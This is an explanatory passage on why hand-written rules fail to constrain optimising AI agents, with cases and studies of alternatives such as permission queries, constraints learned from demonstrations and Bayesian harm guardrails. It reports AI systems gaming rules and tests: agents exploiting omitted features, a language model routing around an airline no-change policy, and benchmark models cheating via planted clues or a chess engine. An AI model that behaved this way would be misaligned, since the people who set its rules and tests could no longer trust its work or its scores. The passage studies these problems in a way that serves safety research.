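r_1:&\quad \text{street closed} \Rightarrow_O \neg\text{enter}\\
r_2:&\quad \text{injured person in street} \Rightarrow_O \text{enter}
\end{aligned}
$$

with $r_2 > r_1$. The subscript $O$ marks the conclusion as a duty. The drone must stay out of a closed street unless someone is injured there, and then it must go in. If nobody has ranked the rules, the logic derives neither duty.

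When no action complies with the rules, the supervisor scores each action by taking the number of rules that support it and subtracting the number it defeats, then lets the agent choose among the highest-scoring actions. The score counts every rule equally, so a minor rule matters as much as a rule against killing someone. If an engineer splits one prohibition into three, it counts three times. In the Pac-Man games, the supervisor needed this score only when scared ghosts trapped the player in a corridor or a dead end.

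Some duties apply only after an agent has broken another. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent must keep a medicine cabinet full, and must place an order if it is not. Shields handle such duties badly because the game used to compute them usually treats every violation as the same final loss, so later actions make no difference. Neufeld and colleagues forbid Pac-Man to eat ghosts, and add the rule that if it does eat one, it must do so while standing still. This imitates the philosopher J. W. Forrester's puzzle, in which Smith must not murder Jones but, if he does, must murder him gently. In one position where moving east, moving west and standing still all risked eating a ghost, the new rule left standing still as the only recommended action.

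What the rules permit after a violation can also affect how often violations happen. In another version, once Pac-Man had eaten one ghost, it was allowed to eat more. Over 1,000 games, it broke the rule 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with about 43 under the plain prohibition. According to the researchers, the agent earned more points from eating ghosts during training, so it learned to enter positions where it could not avoid eating one. They suggest withholding any reward that results from a violation.

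In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) had agents minimise penalties for breaking rules. This method covers exceptions and duties that arise when a rule is broken, but it brings back the problem of setting the right penalties. When one rule has to give way to another, someone has to rank or weight them, and those choices can be wrong in the same way an objective can.

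### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

A fighter pilot who loses consciousness or becomes disoriented can fly a working aircraft into the ground. According to Fabara (2012), this happened to 34 of the US Air Force's F-16s between 1992 and 2004 and killed 24 people. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of these pilots, a trainee who passed out under high acceleration.

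FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains how the designers ranked three requirements. The system must first do no harm, then avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. If it cannot confirm the aircraft's orientation, it switches itself off, because pulling "up" while upside down could fly the aircraft into the ground. It also waits until a collision is imminent, because pilots would turn off a system that kept taking control unnecessarily. The designers therefore accepted that it would miss some collisions. AFRL estimates that it can prevent 98% of collisions.

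The fallback can be this simple because a fighter has enough thrust to climb steeply. Slower aircraft may not be able to climb over a ridge ahead, so their versions choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars three weeks later.

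According to Cruise's November 2023 recall report to the US road-safety regulator, the software was designed to keep the car where it was or move it out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that the cars would stay still in such a case.

Pulling over is a sensible precaution after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. But it is safe only if nobody is under or in front of the car, and the software moved the car without establishing this. The fighter's system has a comparable condition and does nothing unless the aircraft's orientation is known.

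The fighter's designers also had an easier choice. Their system acts only when the aircraft is about to crash, so pulling up can hardly make things worse, and in uncertain cases it leaves the pilot in control. The taxi, by contrast, had already stopped, so moving it could create a new danger, and there was no driver inside to look under the car.

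## How an optimising agent finds what its rules omit

The taxi's software met, by bad luck, a situation that its designers had overlooked. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan can get into such situations without bad luck. If a harmful plan scores highest and no rule forbids it, a thorough search will find it, and the agent will choose it every time.

### The loophole principle

Russell (2019) argues in *Human Compatible* that a list of prohibitions will generally fail to stop a sufficiently intelligent machine from doing something it has an incentive to do. The machine will find a way around the list, or another action with the same effect. He calls this the loophole principle and compares it to tax law, which taxpayers keep getting around even though governments keep rewriting it.

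According to the "nearest unblocked strategy" argument, associated with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, when designers forbid a plan, the agent's next best plan is often nearly the same one, changed just enough to fall outside the rule. The forbidden plan was probably the agent's best, since designers had to forbid it, and similar plans tend to score well for the same reasons.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a forum post that its author later said he no longer really agreed with, gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase because it is rushing. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, then red ones, but rushing still earns reward. A sensible owner would forbid breaking anything, but a broader word helps only if the designers can define it. For example, a chemist would need an enormous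 list to specify which molecules the word "poisonous" covers.

The same thing can happen behind a working shield. In the hot-water tank, the rules cover the water level and the valve but not the temperature, and the agent is rewarded for saving energy. Suppose the heater uses less energy when there is less water to keep warm. The agent then learns to let the level sink to 1 litre before it opens the valve, which the shield permits. The valve has to stay open for three seconds, and at least 3 litres of cold water flow in. One litre at 60°C and three at 12°C make four litres at 24°C, which is too cold for a shower, even though the shield has enforced every rule. The same inflow would cool 50 litres at 60°C only to 57°C.

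The owners add a rule that the level must stay above 30 litres. This works because a short refill now cools the water only to about 56°C, and the agent controls only the valve. When they let it set the thermostat as well, it chooses the lowest setting, so they require the thermometer to read at least 60°C. But the tank has one heating element at the top and another at the bottom, and the thermometer is near the top, so the agent heats only the top.

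### Where the argument fails

The argument applies only to agents that choose plans by their results. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on below one temperature and off above another. If someone blocks the switch, it doesn't look for another way to warm the room.

The agent's environment must also offer too many alternatives for the designers to check them all. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, if the designers forbid a program to play in the centre, anyone can check the eight remaining squares in a minute. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, each corner on three, and each of the other squares on two, so no other square is an equal substitute for the centre.

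Finally, the designers must lack a complete test of what they want. Nobody can list all the good moves in chess, but the rules define checkmate exactly. A program that aims for checkmate doesn't need a rule against each bad move, because bad moves already make checkmate less likely. If the tank's owners could write down everything they want from their hot water, they could make that the objective and would need few other rules.

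When the agent controlled only the valve, the tank was almost as simple as tic-tac-toe, and one rule was enough. Once the agent also controlled the thermostat, it could choose from more plans than the owners had thought through.

### A theorem about omitted features

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Russell on one of the most common mistakes, "omitting something from the objective that you do actually care about". *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, such an omission must lead to a bad outcome.

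In their model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ quantities, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and people's utility $U(s)$ rises with every quantity. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every quantity. At the limit, raising one quantity requires lowering another. Each quantity $s_i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$. The agent maximises an objective that rises with some of the quantities and does not depend on the rest.

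Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because well-being is very hard to measure. The table shows what happens from one possible starting point if no quantity can fall below zero.

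| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| End, if diversity must be at least 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 0 | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| End, if diversity and well-being must each be at least 4 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 11.7 | 19.7 |

At first, the agent makes things better for everyone. Then it keeps going, and people end up worse off than at the start.

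The first theorem states that if the agent settles on a final state, every ignored quantity is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could slightly reduce an ignored quantity and use the freed resources to increase a quantity the objective includes. This would raise the objective, so the state would not be final.

The second theorem concerns how bad the result can be. It requires that for every level of utility $u$, the set

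$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. One way to meet the condition is for each quantity to matter less and less, relative to the resources it uses, as people get more of it. Then for any $u$, however low, full optimisation brings utility down to $u$ or below, provided that an ignored quantity can fall far enough. The table's losses stop at 14.1 because nothing in it can fall below zero.

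### From objectives to rules

The theorem is about objectives, but a rule that quantity $k$ must be at least $c_k$ fits the same model, because it raises the lowest possible value from $b_k$ to $c_k$. The results therefore also apply to any quantity the rules leave out, as the last two rows of the table show. People gain when the rules set a minimum for both diversity and well-being, but with a minimum only for diversity, well-being still falls to zero and people still lose.

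A quantity that appears in a rule but not in the objective ends exactly at the minimum the rule allows, so the designers get the least they were willing to accept. A single omission can also ruin the outcome. If people care about a hundred things and write good rules for ninety-nine, the agent can still use up the hundredth, and the second theorem applies if the hundredth can fall far enough.

This result does not apply in every case. If the rules set an acceptable minimum for everything people care about, the final state is acceptable too. If an ignored quantity does not compete with the objective for resources, the agent gains nothing by reducing it. The theorem also assumes that more of something can always raise the objective, so it does not cover a task that the agent can finish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that optimisation does no harm if the agent must leave every ignored quantity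 unchanged and the objective matches people's preferences about the rest. They concede that this is hard to enforce for a large and unknown set of quantities.

Forbidding an action gives less protection than setting a minimum for a quantity. The rule "Do not set the thermostat below 60°C" blocks one way of cooling the water but sets no minimum for the water's temperature, so the temperature is still an omitted quantity in the theorem's terms.

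### Rule changes in a naval wargame

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had his program Eurisko design fleets for a naval wargame tournament. The rules required each fleet to keep some of its tonnage away from the fighting as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with ships at the front that were moderately damaged. The rules explicitly allowed such swaps, but players had used them only in desperation, near the end of a stalemate.

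The organisers changed the rules for 1982 so that a swap took time. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole let a damaged ship fire on itself and sink so that it would not make the fleet less agile. The organisers were better placed than most people who write rules for agents, because they knew which tactic they wanted to stop and the whole game was written in a rulebook.

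### Stronger agents and faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit a faulty objective more. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an arcade game. For each reward they trained neural networks of different sizes, then scored them on a second reward that expressed the real aim. Larger networks did worse on the real aim in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

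In one task, the agent drives a car that has to merge onto a motorway. The aim is to keep journeys short, but the agent is rewarded for high average speed. Agents with small networks merge and slow the other cars a little, while those with larger networks stop before merging. Stopping raises the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer have to brake, but the stopped car makes no progress.

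Four of the rewards included the right features with the wrong weights, and larger networks produced worse results under only one of them. The other five measured the wrong thing, left something out or covered too small an area, and larger networks produced worse results under four of them. This fits the theorem, although nine cases are few and one is debatable. In that case, larger networks lowered a diabetic patient's health risk but used more insulin, which is a worse result only for a patient who would rather save money. In the arcade game, larger networks did no worse under either faulty reward, so greater capability does not always make a wrong objective more harmful.

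Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad behaviour by comparing each network with a smaller one that people had already approved. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

### An airline's no-change policy

In a case from November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, found ways around a written prohibition in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The benchmark's airline policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets, but it lets these customers change cabin and lets customers in other cabins change flights. The model found that it could upgrade the ticket, then change the flight, and could downgrade the ticket afterwards. In other runs, it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In the model's system card, a report published with its release, Anthropic attributes these workarounds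 to apparent empathy, for example with a customer who had to travel after a death in the family.

A gate that enforced the policy as written would not have stopped the upgrade route. The rule

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{basic economy} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{change flight})$$

holds throughout, because the ticket is no longer basic economy when the flight changes. Designers could replace the predicate with "has ever been basic economy". That closes the upgrade route but leaves cancelling and rebooking open. It also means that a customer who upgraded months ago for the legroom can never change a flight.

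It is not clear that the model did anything wrong, and the policy's wording doesn't settle the question. The benchmark treated refusal as the correct response and scored the change as a failure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade route "legitimate" and notes that the customer pays more, but adds that clever ways round a constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts. An airline that profits from upgrades might approve of the change.

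The problem was easy to fix once someone noticed it. The model stopped using the loopholes when the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent any path to a modification. Anthropic therefore advises companies to write policies precisely, especially when they want to prevent an outcome, not just a particular method. This fix relies on the model understanding a purpose and applying it to cases nobody listed. With a shield, someone would instead have to define "any path to a modification" as a predicate.

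### Measurements from 2026

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight tests to measure how often language models exploit gaps like this. In each test, a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a sales assistant that is short of its quota can log an invalid sale. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the tests at least some of the time. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark, where this kind of training raised the rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

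Training on the task itself may not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes small models trained on text versions of simple grid puzzles with a hidden safety goal. The models were already capable enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they converged on it before ever trying the safe one.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then told the models exactly which exploit to avoid. The exploit rate fell for every model except one that had already rarely exploited the tests, but it did not reach zero. The researchers expect smaller effects in practice, because people writing real instructions will not know every exploit in advance.

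*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in September 2026. Each agent gets a hard task in a setting that calls for honest work, such as a job interview or a competition, and has an opportunity to cheat. For example, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the photograph's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average cheating score, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, 77.9%. For four models, the researchers also added a reminder to the instructions.

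| Average cheating score | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work." | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| "Don't cheat!" | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

The instruction "Don't cheat!" nearly eliminated cheating in one model, even though it doesn't mention any particular exploit. A general instruction can therefore cover cases that a list would miss, if the model understands it and is inclined to follow it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, cheated slightly more after the longer reminder. Nothing enforced these instructions, so the figures measure how readily models look for another route. A gate could still have blocked any route that its designers knew about.

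On matched tasks, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than newer models and cheated less often when they found one. But Claude Opus 5.5, also a recent model, had the lowest score, so a capable model does not have to cheat often. The assignment also affects how often a model cheats. GPT-6 Astra consulted a chess engine in 90% of games when the researchers asked it to show that it could beat the best chess programs, which it cannot do honestly, and in 15% when they asked it to show its chess ability "with other players". Designers who set an impossible target give an agent more reason to look for what the rules omit.

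### Whether many simple rules can suffice

People who argue that rules are hopeless often use a game. One person proposes a goal with a safeguard, another describes a catastrophe that the safeguard permits, and the first adds a rule. After a few rounds, the first person gives up. Optimists reply that this shows rules are hopeless only if the chance of catastrophe stays high no matter how many rules people add. If each rule makes the harmful plan harder to carry out, adding rules is more like debugging a program, and the risk keeps falling.

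One example is an agent that must make at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, without causing any death or shortening anyone's life by more than ten years. Each rule covers gaps in the others. The deadline rules out hiding for decades to build up strength. The agent could release a machine that keeps working after the deadline, but that machine would probably kill someone. Even trying to overpower people without killing them would probably cause an accidental death.

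The bedroom robot example partly supports this reasoning. Putting the toys on the shelf earns 15 points, and pushing them under the bed earns 27. Suppose hiding a toy behind the curtain takes two minutes and earns 21, and every other hiding place takes at least four minutes and earns at most 10. If the designers forbid the bed and the curtain, the shelf is the best plan left, and the robot uses it. The designers therefore need to close only the loopholes that score at least as well as the plan they want.

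Capping the reward helps less. If the designers stop counting points at 15, then the bed, the curtain and the shelf all score the same, so the robot no longer has a reason to prefer the bed but still has none to prefer the shelf.

Some of the paperclip rules are much harder to write than others. A program can easily check a budget and a date, but to check whether an action will indirectly cause a death, it needs a model of everyone the action may affect. Optimists answer that the check only has to catch most deaths, because a plan to overpower humanity would cause so many. Their argument covers only catastrophes, and they accept that ordinary harm is much harder to rule out.

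Critics also object that strict limits make an agent less useful. An agent that considers only the next minute cannot plan a railway, and if safe agents do less, companies will be tempted to build less safe ones. Optimists think generous limits would be enough, since even a cap of a trillion paperclips removes most of the reward for taking over the world.

Both sides accept that any list of rules will have gaps. They disagree about how many harmful plans still score higher than the intended one after people have written the obvious rules, whether those plans are beyond the agent's abilities, and how quickly those abilities will grow. Debugging works if people see each failure and can fix it before the next. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that people often knowingly sign incomplete contracts and plan to renegotiate them later. People can take this approach to an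 agent's rules only if the early failures are small enough to survive.

### Capability on both sides

A more capable agent finds more plans and carries out both harmful and intended ones better. Greater capability is a problem for the rules when it improves the harmful plans more than the intended one. For example, if a stronger robot could reach a new hiding place in one minute, the designers would need another rule. But if it could also reach the shelf in one minute, the shelf would score as well as any hiding place.

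Designers can also use this capability. With an explicitly specified agent, they can run the planner on its model and read the plan before switching the agent on. If the plan puts the toys behind the curtain, they add a rule and run the planner again, repeating this until the best plan is one they accept. If the agent then runs the same planner on the same model from the same starting state, it will not find a better loophole, however powerful the planner is.

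They have to repeat the process whenever they change the model or the available actions, as the tank's owners did by adding the thermostat. Someone also has to recognise a bad plan, and a person reading a list of valve settings can't see that it will lead to a cold shower unless the model includes temperature. The designers may leave temperature out of the model for the same reason they left it out of the rules.

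*Restrictions that are hard to hack*, another forum post, suggests looking for actions that would make no sense without the rule. Parents have told a child to play quietly and will check at midnight. The child can be quiet all evening, or be noisy until 23:59 and then silent for two minutes. That brief silence makes no sense to anyone who doesn't know about the check. Similarly, without the temperature rule, the agent would have no reason to heat only the water around the thermometer. Designers can look for such plans by running the planner with and without each rule. The post's author tried to turn the idea into a general method but soon gave it little chance of working.

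Designers have no complete model of the files, tools and customers a language model will deal with, so they can only test samples of its behaviour. Such testing found the airline loopholes, and stronger AI systems can run far more tests and suggest better rules. But the rule writers have to find every loophole that scores better than honest work, because the agent needs only one. An allowlist changes this by forbidding every action it doesn't name, although a permitted action such as a cabin upgrade can still be part of a plan that nobody foresaw.

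## Ways to rely less on hand-written prohibitions

A list of prohibitions permits whatever its designers forget, whereas an allowlist forbids it, so the agent has to do without it or ask. But someone still has to write the allowlist, and researchers have looked for other things people could supply instead: answers to a few well-chosen questions, demonstrations of good behaviour, evidence about what causes harm, or a policy they already trust.

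### Asking before changing anything

An allowlist can name effects instead of actions. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The user tells the robot that it may change some features and must leave others alone. The user usually leaves many more unmentioned, and the robot treats those as locked too.

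The robot finds its plan with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The robot solves

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x(s,a) = 0 \;\text{ for all } s \in S_{\text{changed}},$$

along with equations that keep the visits consistent with the transition probabilities. $S_{\text{changed}}$ contains every state in which a locked or unmentioned feature differs from its starting value. This is a hard constraint.

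A robot this cautious may take absurd detours, so it asks for permission. It only needs to ask about features that the best plan would change under some combination of answers. To find these features, the robot first plans as if the user had permitted everything and notes what the plan changes. It then plans again with various combinations of those features locked, and stops when no new features turn up. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a switch in an office with a carpet, three boxes and three doors. One of the boxes and one of the closed doors stay unchanged in all of these plans, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them.

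If the user will answer only a limited number of questions, the robot has to choose among the remaining features. Suppose it can ask about two. A route that changes nothing earns 2 points, opening a door earns 7, crossing the carpet earns 9, and crossing the carpet and also moving a box earns 10. For each pair of questions, the robot works out how much it could lose by not having asked a different pair:

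| The robot asks about | Worst case | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| carpet and box | the user would have permitted only the door | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| carpet and door | the user would have permitted the carpet and the box | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| box and door | the user would have permitted the carpet and the box | 10 − 2 = 8 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door, because that pair has the smallest worst-case loss, or *minimax regret*. A greedy method that starts from the best plan would ask about the carpet and the box.

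Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated offices, each a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets placed at random. It always found a question as good as exhaustive search did, and it was much faster than exhaustive search when the robot could ask about more carpets. Its advantage over the greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. A badly chosen question makes the plan slower but never unsafe, since the robot still changes only what the user has permitted. If the robot knows no safe plan at the start, it may need to ask several questions. A sequel, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, tries to minimize the average number of questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

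The guarantee depends on which features the model includes. A user may permit the robot to leave a door open without thinking of the cat. If the model includes the cat's location, the robot can foresee that the cat may get out, and it will keep the door shut or ask. The robot will never ask about anything the model leaves out, whether that is the cat or a vase.

"Never change this" is also a crude instruction. The formula excludes every state in which a box has moved, whoever moved it. In an office where colleagues move boxes, the robot might have to stop them or be left with no plan at all. Zhang and colleagues suggest finer permissions, such as letting the robot open a door if it closes it afterwards. Each refinement gives the user more to decide and the robot more combinations to check.

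### Learning constraints from demonstrations

People who can't list the rules they follow can often still follow them while someone watches. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer hard constraints from such demonstrations. Their method assumes that people usually choose runs with a high reward but sometimes choose worse ones. If $C$ is the set of constraints, the probability of a run $\xi$ that obeys them is

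$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the run's total reward and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all the runs that $C$ permits. A run that breaks a constraint has probability zero. Each added constraint removes runs from the sum and so makes the remaining ones more probable. The constraint that best explains the demonstrations is therefore the one that removes the most probable runs among those that nobody demonstrated.

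Suppose there are three ways to the kitchen. Crossing a rug has a reward of −1, walking round it −2, and going through the garden −6. Ten people all walk round the rug.

| Explanation | Probability that all ten walk round |
|---|---|
| No rule, and crossing the rug has a reward of −1 | about 2 in a million |
| A rule against the rug, and crossing it has a reward of −1 | 83% |
| No rule, and crossing the rug has a reward of −8 | 81% |

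If the reward for crossing really is −1, a rule against the rug is by far the better explanation. Adding a rule against the garden would raise the probability from 83% to 100%, but only because nobody happened to go that way. Without a limit, the method would forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. It therefore adds one constraint at a time, always the one that removes the most probability, and stops when the next would improve the fit by less than a threshold the designers choose.

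Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a simulated 9 × 9 grid with 100 demonstrations. The constraints it found were all real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the ban. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method found the obstacle and also marked three places that were not part of it.

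#### Forbidden or merely unrewarding

The last row of the table shows the main difficulty. Ten people who dislike walking on the rug behave almost exactly like ten people who are not allowed to. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because a low enough reward can always explain why nobody takes an action. The two groups behave differently only when circumstances change. If someone closes the other two routes, the people who dislike the rug will cross it, and the people who are not allowed on it will stay where they are.

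*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, under certain conditions, a learner can replace the constraint with a penalty in the reward. The penalty is the cost multiplied by the Lagrange multiplier for a cap on expected cost. The new reward reproduces the demonstrations, but it may not be what the person was pursuing, and it can then give the wrong behaviour where the constraint does not apply.

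Most methods avoid the problem by assuming that the reward is known. For the volunteers, Scobee and Sastry learned the reward from people who walked through the same space before the obstacle was there, so any later change in routes pointed to a constraint. Another solution is to watch people who want different things. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) gives the example of drivers with different routes and preferences who all keep their distance from other cars. They are unlikely to all share that preference by chance, so a shared rule is the better explanation.

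In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) learn the rules and the preferences together. They mixed 20 demonstrations from two simulated walkers, one that prefers grass and one that prefers rocks, without recording which walker produced which. Their program sorts the demonstrations into groups, estimates a reward for each group, and adds a constraint only if it makes the full set of demonstrations more probable. It correctly found that water was off limits to both walkers, but it also forbade several ordinary squares that neither had visited.

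#### Learning from a better score that nobody took

Scobee and Sastry's method works on small grids. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) built on it, and methods in this line now represent the constraint as a neural network. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a version with two alternating steps. The first trains a policy to maximize the known reward under the current constraint, and the second adjusts the constraint to separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. States that only the policy visits come to count as forbidden. If the policy trains in the real world, it may break the real rule many times before the learned constraint is accurate.

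Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, replace those violations with simulated ones. Their program learns a model of how the robot moves, then slightly changes the expert's actions in a short stretch of a demonstration. If the model predicts that the altered actions would have earned more reward, the program marks them as probably forbidden. The researchers prove that this inference is correct when the predictions are accurate and the expert does as well as the rules allow, because such an expert would have chosen the altered actions if they were permitted.

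In four simulated mazes, the area shared by the inferred and real obstacles, divided by the total area they covered together, averaged 0.71. The main earlier method, which also needs examples of unsafe behaviour, averaged 0.43. In five tasks with simulated robots, policies trained on the learned constraints broke the real constraint 35% to 97% less often than with the earlier method. For one walking robot, violations fell from about 88 steps in a thousand to about 3, a large improvement but still too many violations for a home with a staircase.

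The same reasoning could partly repair the tidying robot's wrong objective. A parent who puts the toys on the shelf earns 15 points, when pushing them under the bed would have earned 27. If the parent is an expert and the written reward is taken as given, there must be rules against using the bed and the curtain, since both score higher than the shelf. The method would not learn to forbid the slower hiding places, but the robot has no reason to use those. As with the diagonal move on the grid, the omission matters only if the robot's task or abilities change.

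People still have to supply the reward, the kinds of constraint to consider and the stopping threshold. Scobee and Sastry's method also needs demonstrations that never break the rule, since a single walker who steps on the rug makes that constraint impossible to learn. The method can also wrongly treat places as forbidden because no expert happened to visit them, though more varied demonstrations can reduce this error. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), the program chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration so that the expert's route will resolve as much of the remaining uncertainty as possible.

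### Blocking actions that a plausible theory calls harmful

An agent can keep several theories about what causes harm instead of settling on one learned rule. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal to weigh several specifications by their probability has a similar aim, but with this guardrail one pessimistic theory can be enough to block an action.

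Each theory $\tau$ predicts what the agent will observe and how likely each action is to cause harm. The designers give every theory a *prior* probability, and Bayes' rule turns this into a *posterior* probability as evidence arrives. Suppose someone asks a household robot to mix two cleaning liquids, and the designers have set the maximum acceptable risk at 5%.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
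|---|---|---|
| The mixture is harmless | 80% | 0.1% |
| It irritates the skin | 15% | 2% |
| It gives off a poisonous gas | 5% | 60% |

The average risk, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is 3.4%, so a guardrail based on the average lets the robot mix the liquids. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail uses the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and every more probable theory. For the poisonous gas theory, this fraction is 0.05/1.00, or 0.05. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the guardrail ignores the gas theory, the highest remaining risk is 2%, and the robot mixes the liquids. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 or less, the highest risk is 60% and the guardrail blocks the action.

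Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, which nobody knows, and $D$ the evidence so far. The researchers prove that if $\alpha < \delta\, P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; \max_{\tau\ \text{plausible}} P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau, D)$$

for every action $a$ at every time. The reason is that the true theory produced the evidence, so the evidence seldom counts heavily against it. With high probability it stays on the list of plausible theories for ever, and the most pessimistic theory on the list must predict at least as much harm as the true one.

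#### The cost of caution

The condition on $\alpha$ is strict. If the designers start with 1,024 equally probable theories and want 95% confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000. A theory that the evidence has almost ruled out can then still block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The agent is given ten yes-or-no facts about each lever but isn't told which ones raise the payout. The machine explodes if a single payout is too high, so the levers that pay best are also the most dangerous. Each game lasts up to 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every lever, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to one, explosions were common. At values in between, the guardrail did slightly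 better or slightly worse than one that used the average risk. The guarantee was therefore useful only at settings too strict for the agent to do useful work.

The permitted risks add up, as they do with step-by-step shields. Even a guardrail that used the true theory often let the agent die when the threshold was 10%, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of death.

#### What the bound assumes

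Developers don't have to write prohibitions, but someone has to arrange for the agent to receive information about harm, a task Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. The agent's hypotheses must also include the true theory. If the robot's designers include no theory in which two cleaning liquids make a gas, mixing them may be safe according to every plausible theory. This is the same mistake as leaving a danger out of a list of prohibitions, although it may be less likely if a program generates a very large set of theories.

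In a realistic setting, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so a neural network would have to estimate it. The paper asks how designers could make sure the agent has not learned to find loopholes in that estimate.

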